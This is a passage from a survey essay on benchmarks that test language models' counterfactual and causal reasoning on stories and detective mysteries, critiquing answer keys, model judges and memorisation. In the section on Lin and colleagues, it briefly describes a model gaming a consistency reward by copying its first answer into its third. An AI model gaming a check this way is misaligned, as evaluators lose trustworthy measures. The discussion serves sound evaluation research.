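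Qin and colleagues also asked people to rate, from 1 to 3, how well each ending respected the changed event:

| Who wrote the endings | BLEU-4 | Respect for the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, trained on human rewrites | 80.1 | 1.46 |
| GPT-2 medium, trained on human rewrites | 76.6 | 1.82 |
| GPT-2 medium, trained on the original stories only | 4.1 | 2.07 |
| People | 65.1 | 2.52 |

The model whose endings overlapped most with the human endings was rated lowest for respecting the change, and its endings overlapped with the human ones more than those did with one another. Across 800 endings, BLEU-4, a measure of this overlap, correlated at 0.68 with how well an ending kept to the original plot, but at −0.18 with how well it respected the change. Current models write far better than these, but BLEU would still reward copying.

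*PASTA* (Ghosh, Koupaee and colleagues, 2023) changes facts that a story implies but never states. In one story a soda spills, and a reader can infer that its lid was loose. A worker instead assumed that the lid was tight and revised the story to fit. The dataset has 10,743 examples, each with a story, an inferred fact, the opposite of that fact and a revised story. The revision can change any sentence, whereas TimeTravel allows changes only to the ending.

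The original and revised stories in PASTA share about 90% of their words, so an overlap score can hardly distinguish a correct revision from an untouched original. Ghosh and colleagues therefore had people judge 200 revisions from each model. A revision passed if it was logical and a reader could infer the new fact from it. T5-large, which was trained on PASTA, did best, with 54% of its revisions passing. GPT-3, which saw only a few examples, had 48.5% pass. Most of the failed revisions made sense but didn't imply the new fact.

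A revision can meet these criteria without answering the question "what would have happened if the lid had been tight?" For example, someone could replace the spill with a scene in which Kate struggles to open her drink. A reader would infer a tight lid and find the story logical, but the story wouldn't show what a tight lid would have prevented. The raters also scored how much each revision changed the story, but that score didn't affect whether the revision passed.

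### Training against a model judge

*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) returned to TimeTravel but stopped using human endings as the standard. Three people first rated 200 endings, some written by people and some by models, without knowing which were which. In one ending, Evan goes to buy a bicycle but forgets his money, then looks round the shop for something else he can afford. Two raters judged this fully logical, and one explained that Evan might have forgotten the bicycle money but still have his usual pocket money. The third gave it the lowest rating because a man without money can't afford anything. Both interpretations are defensible because the story leaves open which money Evan forgot.

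They then trained three small models, using a language model as the judge. The model being trained writes 16 endings to a story, the judge scores them, and training makes endings like the high-scoring ones more likely. The most successful judge counted plot stages from a theory by the literary scholar Tzvetan Todorov, in which something upsets a stable situation, the characters recognise the problem and try to repair it, and a new stable situation follows.

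A different judge, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the results. It rated each ending from 1 to 3 for whether it contradicted itself, whether its events were connected, and whether it was as complete a story as the original. Only the lowest of the three ratings counted. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Judge's rating | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 2.08 | 0.34 |
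| On human endings | 2.26 | 0.81 |
| Against the judge | 2.55 | 0.09 |
| *Human endings, for comparison* | 2.81 | – |

One changed story begins with a plane crash that kills Kimmy and everyone else on board. The model trained on human endings copied the original ending, in which Kimmy and her classmates go sightseeing in Paris and she is very excited. The model trained against the judge wrote that searchers found the wreckage on the ocean floor.

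The second ending is obviously better. A fourth reader, one of the paper's authors, compared endings to only 50 stories without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the judge-trained model 72% of the time. But an ending can be coherent without being the one that would have followed. The judge's three criteria don't cover whether the model kept the events that the change would have left alone. BLEU fell to 0.003 and 0.002 for the other two models, so almost none of the original wording survived. Those models may have paraphrased the events that should stay or dropped them, and the ratings don't distinguish the two.

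A better judge might not help much, because readers also disagree with each other. Gemini's ratings of whether an ending was logical had a correlation of only 0.34 with the median human rating, but the average reader's correlation with the median of the other two readers was lower, at 0.24. Liu and colleagues conclude that storytelling may be too subjective for universal benchmarks.

### Stories written from a causal structure

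Deciding what causes what before writing the story leaves less room for disagreement. CLadder (Jin and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark of this kind, starts from a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and a formal question about that graph. It then puts both into words, so the correct answer comes from a calculation. In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) criticize CLadder for requiring models to calculate probabilities. A model that understands the causes but makes an arithmetic mistake gets the same mark as one that doesn't understand them.

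*CoBe*, by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, keeps the causal structure and drops the arithmetic. The model must rewrite each of 2,377 scenarios, which average 38 words, as it would have gone if something had been different. The researchers wrote a core set by hand and removed any scenario in which it was unclear what caused what. They then produced variations with the help of a language model and checked these themselves.

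They explain the task with an old example from philosophy. Let $A=1$ if Oswald shoots Kennedy, $C=1$ if someone else does, and $D=1$ if Kennedy dies. Kennedy dies if anybody shoots him, so

$$D = \max(A, C).$$

According to the text, Oswald shot him and acted alone, so $A=1$, $C=0$ and $D=1$. Now compare two sentences:

- *If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did.* This keeps the death and gives up the claim that Oswald was the killer. With $D=1$ and $A=0$, the equation gives $C=1$.
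- *If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, Kennedy would have lived.* This keeps the fact that nobody else was shooting. With $C=0$ and $A=0$, the equation gives $D=0$.

Both sentences are correct, but only the second is counterfactual. Raghavan and colleagues call the first kind of reasoning associational, because it relies on what usually goes along with the changed fact. They suspect that language models reason this way even when the question is counterfactual.

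Each scenario comes with a checklist. In one scenario, rain has soaked the field, so Timmy's soccer practice is cancelled, and the model must rewrite the story with badminton practice instead. The new version must keep the rain, drop the wet venue and the cancellation, and change words like "so" to match. Other checklists require a quantity to move in the right direction, or an unstated background fact to stay the same. An answer passes only if it meets every item on its list. This allows many different endings, unlike a comparison with one human ending.

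GPT-5.4-Pro passed 55.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.4%. Gemma-27B, a much smaller model, was close behind with 48.5%. These models were recent in April 2026, and the results may not apply to later ones. The most common mistake was to change something that the new event couldn't have affected. In one story, Professor Vance notices that the sky is always clear when he listens to classical music on the way to the observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. When asked what would have happened if he had played classical music, Gemini said the sky would have been clear. In another, a surgeon sees a broken femur on a scan and schedules an operation. When asked to have him recommend physiotherapy instead, Claude also removed the fracture from the story.

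Claude may have been trying to write a sensible case rather than failing at causal reasoning. The prompt asked for a rewritten text, and it would be strange for a doctor in that text to send a patient with a broken femur to physiotherapy. Raghavan and colleagues phrased each request in three ways and got nearly the same scores, but all three phrasings asked for a rewrite. A direct question, such as whether the bone would still have been broken, would show whether the model knows the answer.

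The checklists also depend on what readers know about the world. Readers of Timmy's story must already know that people play badminton indoors, and readers of Vance's must know that music can't move clouds, since neither fact is in the text. A reader who expects a little magic in fiction could take the coincidence in Vance's story as a hint that the music did move the clouds. The Reality Principle supports the answer key in both cases.

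Claude Opus 4.7 was also the judge that applied the checklists. It came last of the three leading models, so it showed no obvious sign of favouring itself, and Raghavan and colleagues report that its verdicts agreed closely with those of three human experts.

### One item, from equations to answer

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, use an example about a student from a low-income family. Without tutoring she studies 5 hours a week and scores 78 in an exam. With tutoring she would have studied 9 hours and scored 85. They give these values but not the equations behind them. Here is one pair of equations for low-income students that produces them, where $X$ is 1 with tutoring and 0 without, $M$ is hours of study and $Y$ is the score:

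$$M = 5 + 4X, \qquad Y = 73 + M + 3X + U.$$

$U$ stands for everything else that affects this student's score, such as how well she slept. It is 0 for the student who scored 78.

We can now write a story. *Dana comes from a low-income family. She had no tutoring, studied five hours a week and scored 81.* What would she have scored with tutoring? Pearl's three steps give the answer:

1. Infer the background. Since $81 = 73 + 5 + 0 + U$, we get $U = 3$.
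2. Change the event by setting $X = 1$.
3. Recompute. Dana studies $5 + 4 = 9$ hours and scores $73 + 9 + 3 + 3 = 88$.

Yang and colleagues' formula leaves out $U$. It computes the new score from the tutoring, the new study time and the family's income, so it gives 85 for every low-income student, including Dana. That is the right answer for a low-income student we know nothing else about, but it ignores that Dana did three points better than expected. The omission doesn't affect their example, because that student has $U = 0$.

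The story about Dana doesn't include the equations, so nobody could work out the 88 from it alone. A test can provide the equations, which turns it largely into algebra, or it can ask only whether her score would have been higher. CoBe takes the second approach when it checks the direction in which a quantity changes.

### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Yang and colleagues split counterfactual reasoning into four stages and tested each separately. The model has to pick out the variables, draw the causal graph, recognise which variable the question changes, and work out what follows. At each stage, they gave the model the correct answers to the earlier stages, so that one mistake wouldn't cause others. They used 11 existing datasets covering text, images, mathematics and code. CRASS, a set of 274 short "what if" questions, is the most story-like.

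Models did well at drawing the graph and recognising the change. The graphs were easy to draw partly because they all use the same four kinds of variable, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The next table compares F1 scores (0 to 100) on two other tasks, naming the outcome in the original scenario and inferring the outcome after the change.

| | GPT-5, original outcome | GPT-5, new outcome | Llama 4 Scout, original outcome | Llama 4 Scout, new outcome |
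|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRASS (text) | 91.7 | 88.0 | 87.4 | 63.5 |
| COCO (text and images) | 73.4 | 70.1 | 72.1 | 42.7 |
| Open-Critic (code) | 70.6 | 69.4 | 69.0 | 39.2 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that language models can't reason well enough along causal chains, even when given the correct graph. This fits Llama 4 Scout, which lost between 24 and 30 points on these datasets, better than it fits GPT-5, which lost fewer than four. GPT-5's lower scores on images and code seem to come mostly from difficulty reading the original scenario.

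Some of the answer keys are also doubtful. In one example, a person running a marathon collapses, and the model must name the step between the running and the collapse. The expected answer is dehydration. One prompting method led models to answer "overexertion" or "lack of training". Yang and colleagues call these answers over-analysis that the text doesn't support, but the text doesn't mention dehydration either.

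Yamin and colleagues studied the causal knowledge that a counterfactual answer depends on. They had a language model write stories from chains of events, then asked questions of the form "does this event cause that one?" In a sample of 150, three graduate students who hadn't seen the chains recovered them from the text over 98% of the time, so the stories were clear. The main results are for GPT-4o, released in 2024.

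GPT-4o did very well when a story presented events in causal order and much worse when it presented them backwards. In one backwards story, a charity fundraiser comes first, followed by the wine tasting that made it possible and then the art exhibition that led to the tasting. GPT-4o tended to treat whatever came first in the text as the cause, and longer stories made this worse.

It also relied on what it already knew about the world. One story says that a stressful job caused a lack of sleep, which made a woman unusually cheerful. By the story's own account, the job led to her happiness, but a model that goes by general knowledge will deny it. Yamin and colleagues measured this effect with chains from a database of real causal claims, using sentences taken from real web pages:

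| Method | Story agrees with the model's prior knowledge | Story conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 90.9% | 52.1% |
| Ask it to reason step by step | 89.2% | 57.6% |
| Have it draw the causal graph, then read off the answer | 97.9% | 93.2% |

In the last row, the model lists all the causal links in the story without ever seeing the question, and a program follows the links from one event to the other. This method also removed most of the difficulty with stories told backwards. When the researchers gave the list of links back to the model along with the story, the benefit for backwards stories disappeared.

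This resembles the PDDL-MIND result on belief questions, where GPT-4o did much better once it had turned the story into a list of actions. GPT-4o could evidently find the causal links in these stories but often didn't use them when it answered. It may also have taken some of the direct questions to be about the real world, despite the prompt's instruction to go by the story. The graph helped little with stories where one event had several causes or effects.

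Knowing that one event caused another isn't enough to determine what would have happened without the first. In a story, Oswald's shot may cause Kennedy's death, but if a second gunman was waiting, Kennedy would have died even without that shot. Yamin and colleagues didn't test such questions but suggest them for future work.

### Running the story again

In a text game such as *Zork*, the player types commands and a program describes what happens. A researcher can save the complete state of the game at any moment, then restore it later, enter a different command and see what follows. Nobody has to judge whether the new outcome is plausible, because the game's rules determine it.

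The programs that generate belief stories keep a similar record, and we could rerun them in the same way. Suppose we go back to the point before Mara leaves the room and delete her exit. The next event on the list is Tom moving the letter to the coat, so the program moves it and updates Mara's belief to "coat". This tells us what Mara would believe if she had stayed and Tom had still moved the letter. The program can determine whether Tom would have moved it with Mara in the room only if someone has given it a rule for how he acts.

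Many games also use random numbers, and these need care. Let $s$ be the saved state, $a$ the action, and $u$ the random numbers that the game draws afterwards. The outcome is

$$y = f(s, a, u).$$

The counterfactual outcome of a different action $a'$ is $f(s, a', u)$, with the same random numbers $u$ as in the actual run. Drawing new random numbers instead shows what tends to happen after $a'$. Suppose Ines has a 30% chance of coming back for her umbrella, whatever Tom does, and in the actual run she comes back. She would also have come back if Tom had left the letter alone, because the letter had no effect on her return. A program that restores the game and draws new numbers will have her stay away 70% of the time.

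Restoring the random number generator along with the game doesn't always solve this. Suppose the generator produces 0.2 and then 0.9, and Ines comes back if her number is below 0.3. In the actual run Tom waits, which uses no random number, so Ines gets 0.2 and comes back. If we restore the game and have Tom try to pick a lock instead, the game uses 0.2 to decide whether he succeeds, so Ines gets 0.9 and stays away. Picking the lock affected her return only by using up her number, though it looks as if it kept her out of the house. We can prevent this by assigning a separate random number to each event in advance, so that the one for Ines's return is 0.2 in every run.

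Like $U$ in Dana's story, these fixed numbers are the part of the background that the change does not affect. Dana's $U$ has to be inferred from her score, but a program can look up the numbers it used.

But the reader of the story doesn't have the program, so the test still has to state Tom's rule or give enough evidence to infer it, such as an earlier evening when Mara stayed in the room and Tom left the letter alone.

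A researcher could also ask a language model what would happen next instead of using the program. The results on code in Yang and colleagues' study suggest that this is risky. In one dataset, HumanEval-Exe, the model must work out what a piece of code would do under a changed condition. GPT-5 scored 71.5 on the new outcome, Gemini 2.5 Pro 49.4 and Llama 4 Scout 41.2. Code follows exact rules, so running it would have given the correct result every time. Those three models are no longer current, but even a much better one would be a poor source for an answer key when the program is available.

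### Changing an event and changing it back

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a test that needs no answer key. The model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. Since the third question should be the same as the first, the two answers should match. For the letter story it would go like this:

1. Where is the letter? *In the vase.*
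2. Suppose Tom hadn't moved it the second time. Where would it be? *In the coat.*
3. Now suppose that he had moved it the second time after all. Where would it be? *In the vase.*

They call this double counterfactual consistency. The model gives three answers, $\hat{Y}_1$, $\hat{Y}_2$ and $\hat{Y}_3$, and scores 1 if $\hat{Y}_1 = \hat{Y}_3$ and 0 otherwise.

That rule doesn't use the counterfactual answer, $\hat{Y}_2$. A model that said "in the hat" at the second step would still score 1, and so would one that ignored every change and said "in the vase" three times. Lin and colleagues argue that the third answer depends on handling the second step correctly. This is partly true, because the model has to invent the change and then write its reversal. Phi-4 failed in one of their examples because it hadn't reversed the change properly. But a model can reverse a change without knowing what the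 change would have caused.

Lin and colleagues tested small open models on mathematics and code, not on stories. On a set of questions about short Python programs, the models were generally consistent more often than they were correct. The measure separates consistency from accuracy, which the researchers see as an advantage, but this also means that a consistent model can be wrong every time.

The method is more useful as a filter. If the first and third answers differ, something has gone wrong, and the model can try again until they agree, which took about four attempts on average. This improved most models' scores on school mathematics problems with an added condition, but results on altered Python programs were mixed. If training rewards consistency, the model can learn to copy its first answer into the third, because it writes all three in one reply. Lin and colleagues stopped training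 early to prevent this, and suggest generating the answers separately where copying matters more.

### Who vouches for an extracted graph?

Most stories come without equations or a program. *Shadow-Loom* (Wilmot, 2026) tries to supply them afterwards. A language model reads a narrative and extracts a graph of its characters, events, beliefs and causal links. To answer "what if Macbeth refuses to murder Duncan?", ordinary code changes that event in a copy of the graph and works out the effects. A language model then writes the result as prose. Finally, the system extracts a graph from the new prose and checks it for "miracle steps", changes that nothing in the plan accounts for.

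Like PDDL-MIND, this method uses code to keep track of events, so Macbeth's refusal isn't lost partway through. Yamin and colleagues' results also give some reason to trust a model's graph more than its direct answers. But they built their short stories from known chains of events and stated nearly every causal link outright. Shakespeare didn't write *Macbeth* from a graph, so there is no original to check the extracted graph against.

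Wilmot considers stories a good place to test this kind of reasoning because their ground truth is "finite and authored". That is right about what happens in *Macbeth* and mostly right about who knows what, but not about what would have happened if Macbeth had refused to kill Duncan. Lady Macbeth has drugged the guards and laid out their daggers, and says she would have killed Duncan herself if he hadn't looked like her father as he slept. The king survives the night in a graph where only Macbeth can kill him. He dies in one where Lady Macbeth takes over if her husband refuses, unless the resemblance stops her again, and the code will compute either answer without error.

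The system's checks can't show which of these graphs matches the play, because they only test whether the new prose follows the plan that the code produced. Whether one event changes another also depends on a threshold that Wilmot chose for simplicity. He acknowledges these limits, describing the system as a research artefact and warning that extraction errors can spread, and he reports no results on outside benchmarks.

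Researchers could test the extractor by running it on stories from a generator, whose rules are known, and counting the links it gets wrong. A good result would justify trusting it on similar stories. For *Macbeth*, several careful readers could draw the graph independently. An answer key based on the links they agreed on would have the same standing as any other key based on a consensus of readers. If they disagreed about Lady Macbeth, the key could list the answer that follows from each graph, and graders could give a model one of the graphs and mark whether it reasons correctly from it.

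## Mysteries and other fiction written for human readers

Some researchers test models on fiction that people read for pleasure, most often detective stories, whose solutions can serve as answer keys.

### The case for richer fiction

*The Tatort Test of Intelligence* (Kramer, Baur and Reinhardt, 2026) proposes a test in which a machine watches a 90-minute episode of *Tatort*, a German television crime series, and explains every relevant detail. The machine would have to identify the characters and their relationships, follow their changing alliances, infer what each character believes and wants, name the culprit and justify its answer.

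Kramer and colleagues call their proposal to use the crime drama *Tatort* as a test "somewhat tongue-in-cheek", but they argue for it seriously. Most tests isolate one ability, while someone watching a crime drama needs many at once for an hour and a half. If a character lingers over a telephone before dialling, viewers notice hesitation and perhaps a fear of exposure. They can recognise shame or jealousy as a motive only because they know how people live. The researchers also like *Tatort* because several broadcasters compete to make it, which they think keeps the episodes fairly free of the genre's clichés.

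Their first results come from four scripts of the radio version. For each script, four people independently listed suspects every three scenes, and the language model Nemotron Ultra 253B did the same. The model usually named far more suspects and prime suspects than the people did.

That could mean the model fails to rule people out, or only that it has a looser idea of what a suspect is. We can't tell which from the script, because it establishes who committed the crime but not whom a listener should suspect after the twelfth scene. To decide whom a listener should suspect, Kramer and colleagues rely on agreement among their annotators. They acknowledge that the full test still needs precise measures and a pass mark.

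### When the author's solution is a fair answer key

Writers of detective fiction have a standard called fair play: the mystery should be hard, but a careful reader should have a real chance of solving it. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2026) expresses this idea mathematically.

They imagine different kinds of reader, each of whom gives every suspect a probability and revises it as the story goes on. The *gullible reader* follows whichever clue is most prominent. The *brilliant reader* makes the best use of the clues in the story but knows nothing else. The *know-it-all reader* also knows how such stories are written, including the habits of the author or model that produces them.

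The main example is Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, in which the killer is the narrator, Dr Sheppard, who used a dictaphone to fake an alibi. The gullible reader trusts him and suspects the victim's stepson, who has disappeared. The brilliant reader notices that someone moved a chair and works out that it had hidden the dictaphone.

Wagner and colleagues measure how badly informed a reader $M$ is by comparison with the know-it-all reader $M_*$:

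$$H(M_*; M) = -\sum_{y} p_{M_*}(y)\,\log_2 p_M(y),$$

where $y$ runs over the suspects. (The choice of base 2 here gives the answer in bits.) With four suspects, a reader who has no idea gives each of them 1/4 and scores 2 bits. Suppose the know-it-all reader is by now practically certain. A brilliant reader who gives the true culprit 90% scores 0.15 bits, and a gullible reader who gives him 5% scores 4.3. The gullible reader is worse off than someone with no idea, which is what Wagner and colleagues call strong surprise.

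They measure a story's coherence by how far its clues lower the brilliant reader's score, here from 2 bits to 0.15. No single reader can find a story both highly coherent and highly surprising in this sense, because every bit the clues remove leaves less room for surprise. A fair story therefore needs one reader whom it misleads and another whom it informs, though they can be the same person before and after learning the solution.

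When a mystery is used as a test, a model might also find the culprit without using the clues. Wagner and colleagues rule this out with a condition called *clue sufficiency*, which requires that, at each step, the brilliant reader learn about as much from the clues as the know-it-all reader learns from everything.

The following mystery breaks the condition. Someone has stolen Mara's letter, and the first page introduces four suspects but no evidence against them. Its author has written 20 earlier mysteries with the same four types of character.

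| Suspect | Times this type was guilty in 20 stories | Brilliant reader | Know-it-all reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nephew, short of money | 2 | 25% | 10% |
| The bad-tempered gardener | 2 | 25% | 10% |
| The nervous cook | 2 | 25% | 10% |
| The kindly doctor who helps the detective | 14 | 25% | 70% |

The brilliant reader's score is still 2 bits, while the know-it-all reader's has fallen to 1.36. The 0.64-bit difference comes entirely from the author's habits. A model that has learned them can answer "the doctor" every time and get 70% of such stories right without reading past the first page. A designer could check for this by removing the clues but keeping the cast, and seeing whether models still beat chance.

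Clue sufficiency doesn't guarantee that anyone can solve the story. If an author picks the culprit by drawing lots after writing the last clue, neither reader learns anything before the solution, so the gap between them is zero and the condition holds. A fair answer key also needs a solution and clues that lower the brilliant reader's score. Dickens died before he finished *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, and other writers have since supplied different endings, but even the know-it-all reader can't tell which one Dickens would have chosen.

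Wagner and colleagues used language models as simulated readers to measure stories written by other models. Many of the stories were surprising or coherent, but few were both. People also rated published stories as fairer than generated ones. This is a good reason to build tests from published mysteries, though their endings may already be in models' training data.

### Puzzles from a website and novels from the library

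*True Detective*, a 2023 benchmark by Maksym Del and Mark Fishel, uses puzzles of about 1,200 words from a website where visitors try to pick the culprit from a list. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) reports that human accuracy was between 40% and 60%, and that GPT-4 scored 38%. The human figure comes from the website's own statistics, so little is known about the people it covers.

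Recent models score higher on the benchmark. In *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 27 existing tests of how well models infer explanations from evidence, the best score on a sample of 50 of these puzzles was 73.3%. Models have improved since 2023, but they may also have trained on the website. The two scores also come from different prompts and different selections of puzzles, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress in reasoning alone.

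*WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) tested whether language models could name the culprit in novels and short stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. GPT-4-turbo did so 83.5% of the time, GPT-4o 82.7% and GPT-4o-mini 74.1%.

These scores are weak evidence that the models reasoned from clues. Gupta took most of the answers from study guides and similar services, and accepts that models have probably memorised them. The books also name their culprits in the closing chapters, and Gupta does not describe removing those chapters. If they were left in, a model could copy the culprit's name from Holmes's explanation at the end of *The Hound of the Baskervilles*.

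To test for memorisation, Gupta changed the characters' names. Swapping them all lowered accuracy slightly. According to the results section, replacing them with names from *Harry Potter*, Hollywood or Bollywood raised accuracy, but according to the abstract, widely recognised names lowered it. Either result would be hard to interpret if the solution is still in the text, because a model that had never seen the book could read the culprit's new name there.

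Some of the stories are also odd choices. *Crime and Punishment* shows the murder as it happens, early in the book, so there is no culprit to detect. For the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", the answer key names John Straker, a racehorse trainer. Straker is the villain, since he was trying to injure a racehorse, but he is also the man who dies, and Holmes reveals that the horse killed him in self-defence. A model that answers "the horse" would get no credit, even though that answer matches Holmes's solution.

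More than half of the listed titles are by Conan Doyle. By Wagner and colleagues' measures, his Holmes stories are less fair to readers than Christie's mysteries.

### A board game that models had probably not seen

Leelawat and Griffin found mysteries that models were unlikely to have memorised in *Watson & Holmes*, a board game in which players race to solve a case. Each case works only once, and the publisher doesn't release the texts in digital form. (A tutorial case is free online.)

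They removed the bidding and other strategy, leaving a test for one player at a time. The player reads an introduction and a few questions, and writes down first answers. The player then chooses a location, reads its card and answers all the questions again, repeating this until no cards are left. The 11 scored cases average 2,900 words and have 37 questions in all.

One question in the tutorial asks exactly how John Bont died. Foam around his mouth suggests poison, and someone has recently bought strychnine and a medical kit. But strychnine is too bitter for anyone to swallow without noticing, and Bont has a small puncture wound in his chest, so the answer is that someone injected him.

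Each answer earns between 0 and 3 points. The final score is the average after the last card, and the progressive score is the average over every stage, so solving the case early raises it. The overall score is the mean of the two.

| | Progressive | Final | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 1.81 | 2.46 | 2.14 |
| GPT-5 | 1.79 | 2.41 | 2.10 |
| *Best person* | 1.29 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| o1 | 1.35 | 1.97 | 1.66 |
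| GPT-4.1 | 1.05 | 1.86 | 1.45 |
| *Average person* | 1.02 | 1.83 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 1.32 | 1.10 |

After all the evidence had been revealed, GPT-5 was only slightly ahead of the best person. Most of its lead came from reaching good answers sooner.

The human players were five computer science undergraduates at University College London. Leelawat and Griffin paid them by the hour and doubled the pay of whoever did best on each case. Players who spent 75 minutes on a case scored about 0.60 higher on average than those who spent 50. That might reflect effort or ability, but Leelawat and Griffin suspect that the bonus discouraged players who saw little chance of winning it. If so, the human average is lower than it could have been.

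GPT-4.1 graded all the answers. On a set of sample answers, it gave the same mark as a human marker 87.4% of the time, compared with 88.6% agreement between two human markers. The researchers had written those samples themselves, so the check doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 is equally reliable on answers from models. GPT-4.1 was also one of the models tested, though its grades placed it well below GPT-5.

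Leelawat and Griffin report that models rose from the lowest quarter of human performance to about the top 5% over nine months of 2025. The second figure assumes that human scores follow a bell curve. The five players' scores have a standard deviation of 0.315, so GPT-5 is

$$\frac{2.10 - 1.43}{0.315} \approx 2.1$$

standard deviations above their average, which corresponds to the 98th percentile. But five people are a weak basis for estimating how much human scores vary. A calculation that allows for this, using a *t* distribution, puts GPT-5 at about the 92nd percentile. Leelawat and Griffin's own analysis also takes account of the small number of questions and gives a range from the 86th to the 100th. The safer conclusion is that GPT-5 did better than all five of these students.

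They attribute about half of the rise to steady progress and half to the arrival of reasoning models. The rise looks so steep partly because it is measured from the level of models without reasoning training. OpenAI's o1, which they date to September 2024, scored at the 77th percentile, so at least one model was well above the lowest quarter before 2025 began.

GPT-5 was already ahead of the average person after the introduction, before it had read any cards. Leelawat and Griffin found that its early answers were "bold leaps supported by multiple slight clues", and that its lead was larger on questions that required more generalising from experience. The early lead could come from skilled use of evidence, or from guessing by the conventions of the genre, because GPT-5 has surely read far more detective fiction than five students have. Comparing its first guesses with and without the clues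 in the introduction would help to separate these explanations.

Models did worse relative to people on longer cases. This is surprising because the longest case has only about 4,000 words, far fewer than these models can accept. With just 11 cases, though, length is hard to separate from other things that make a case difficult, such as the number of suspects.

Fiction.liveBench, a benchmark from the online fiction site Fiction.live, separates them better. It starts with a story cut down to the passages that matter for a question, then restores more and more of the rest, so the question stays the same as the text grows.

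Leelawat and Griffin expected the best models to reach the top of their scale by the end of 2026. The highest score they consider achievable is at least 2.45, since nobody can answer most questions before reading several cards. The newest model they tested is GPT-5, from August 2025, and testing later models would require a new run.

### Right answers and bad reasons

A model that picks the right suspect out of four may have guessed, so Salimi and colleagues also examined the reasoning that models wrote before answering. They used another model, gpt-oss-120b, to judge each step.

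One of Salimi and colleagues' examples comes from MuSR, a benchmark of machine-written mysteries. A blowgun dart has killed a dancer called Nathaniel, and the suspects are Clara and Homer. Both have a motive and know how to use a blowgun, but only Clara was near the dance studio. Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly chose Clara. Salimi and colleagues present this as a right answer disconnected from its reasoning, because the model's last step is about Homer and the judge marked that step as unhelpful.

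Gemini's reasoning is better than that. Its last step is that nothing in the story places Homer at the scene, which is a good reason to choose Clara when there are only two suspects. Salimi and colleagues reviewed samples of the judge's work but didn't systematically measure its accuracy, and this case suggests that its marks need checking.

The prompt is a bigger problem because it gave Gemini the rule that the culprit is the suspect with means, motive and opportunity. A model can then solve the mystery by checking each suspect for all three and ruling out anyone who lacks one, without having to work out what makes a good explanation.

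A second example, from *True Detective*, shows how such a hint can backfire. Louis dies in a department store's fitting room. The salesman last saw him alive at 10:36. The culprit, Justin, went into the fitting room at 10:45 and left the department at 11:04 without buying anything. GPT-5.6 Luna called Justin "a likely suspect" but wondered whether he was a red herring, and named Ed, who had left the fitting room before the salesman last saw Louis.

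Salimi and colleagues conclude that the model gathered the evidence but failed to draw the conclusion. They had warned the model in their prompt that "the obvious reading is usually wrong" in these puzzles, but they don't discuss this warning. It may have led the model to reject Justin, who was the obvious suspect. Running the puzzle again without the warning would show whether it did.

Salimi and colleagues found that, across many puzzles and other tasks, reasoning that led to correct answers used 72% of the available observations, compared with 61% for incorrect answers. The difference is in the expected direction but modest, so models often answer incorrectly even after using most of the evidence.

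Zou and Xu (2026), in *WORTH Benchmark*, score the evidence directly. They wrote two murder mysteries in Chinese, deciding on the key clues first and then disguising them. A model reads the whole story and must pick out both the key sentences and the people who took part in the crime. In one story, a man limps on his left leg after a fight and walks with a crutch under his left arm. The authors intend this as a clue that he is faking, since people normally use a crutch on the other side. (Someone with a real injury might also get this wrong.)

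The first story has 12 key sentences and three culprits. Six models each read it five times in August 2026. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol found the most key sentences (3.4) but the fewest culprits (0.8). DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the fewest key sentences (2.2) but the most culprits (1.6), and it never accused anyone innocent. A test that scored only key sentences or only culprits would have missed one of these differences.

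In the second story, 31 of the 37 usable answers wrongly included the same three people. Zou and Xu see this as a sign that the story's misdirection worked on every model. But the story goes back over the murder from the first story before describing two more, and the prompt asked only who the "homicide participants" were. Two of the three people were guilty of the earlier murder. The ambiguity of the question, which Zou and Xu acknowledge, could explain much of the agreement.

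The first story has a similar difficulty, because one of its guilty people is the narrator, who unknowingly helped to cause the death. No model selected him, though some answers described what he had done, and one called him an innocent tool. Those models understood the event but disagreed with the authors about what makes someone a participant.

Deciding which sentences count as evidence is harder still, because readers can reasonably disagree with a mystery's author about this even when the author has settled who did it. In the second story, the killers strangle a man and hang him from a tree, and the only footprints leading to it are his own. Every usable answer chose the sentence that reports this, but it earned no points because Zou and Xu regard it as the puzzle to be explained, not a clue. They had told the models to choose sentences relevant to the method of the crime, and this one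 clearly is.

The models also tended to choose evidence of guilt over evidence of innocence. In the second story, 25 answers chose a sentence that casts suspicion on someone, and none chose the neighbouring sentence, which gives an alibi. The alibi is weak, since it covers the person only "most of the time", but in the first story, too, no answer chose either of two sentences that clear suspects. Zou and Xu have not yet reported how people do on the same stories, so it is unclear whether this is a weakness of models or a mark of good mystery writing.

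### Finding a plot hole

MuSR's story about Nathaniel contains a mistake. It introduces Homer as a janitor and later calls him the victim's financial adviser. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, built a test around mistakes of this kind, which they call continuity errors. Using Lewis's notion of truth in a story, they count a statement $\phi_e$ as a continuity error if the rest of the story makes it false:

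$$\text{isTrue}(f, \mathcal{F} \setminus \{\phi_e\}) \implies \text{isTrue}(f, \neg\phi_e).$$

Here $f$ is the story and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of statements that are true in it. A fuller version also lets readers use what they know about the world.

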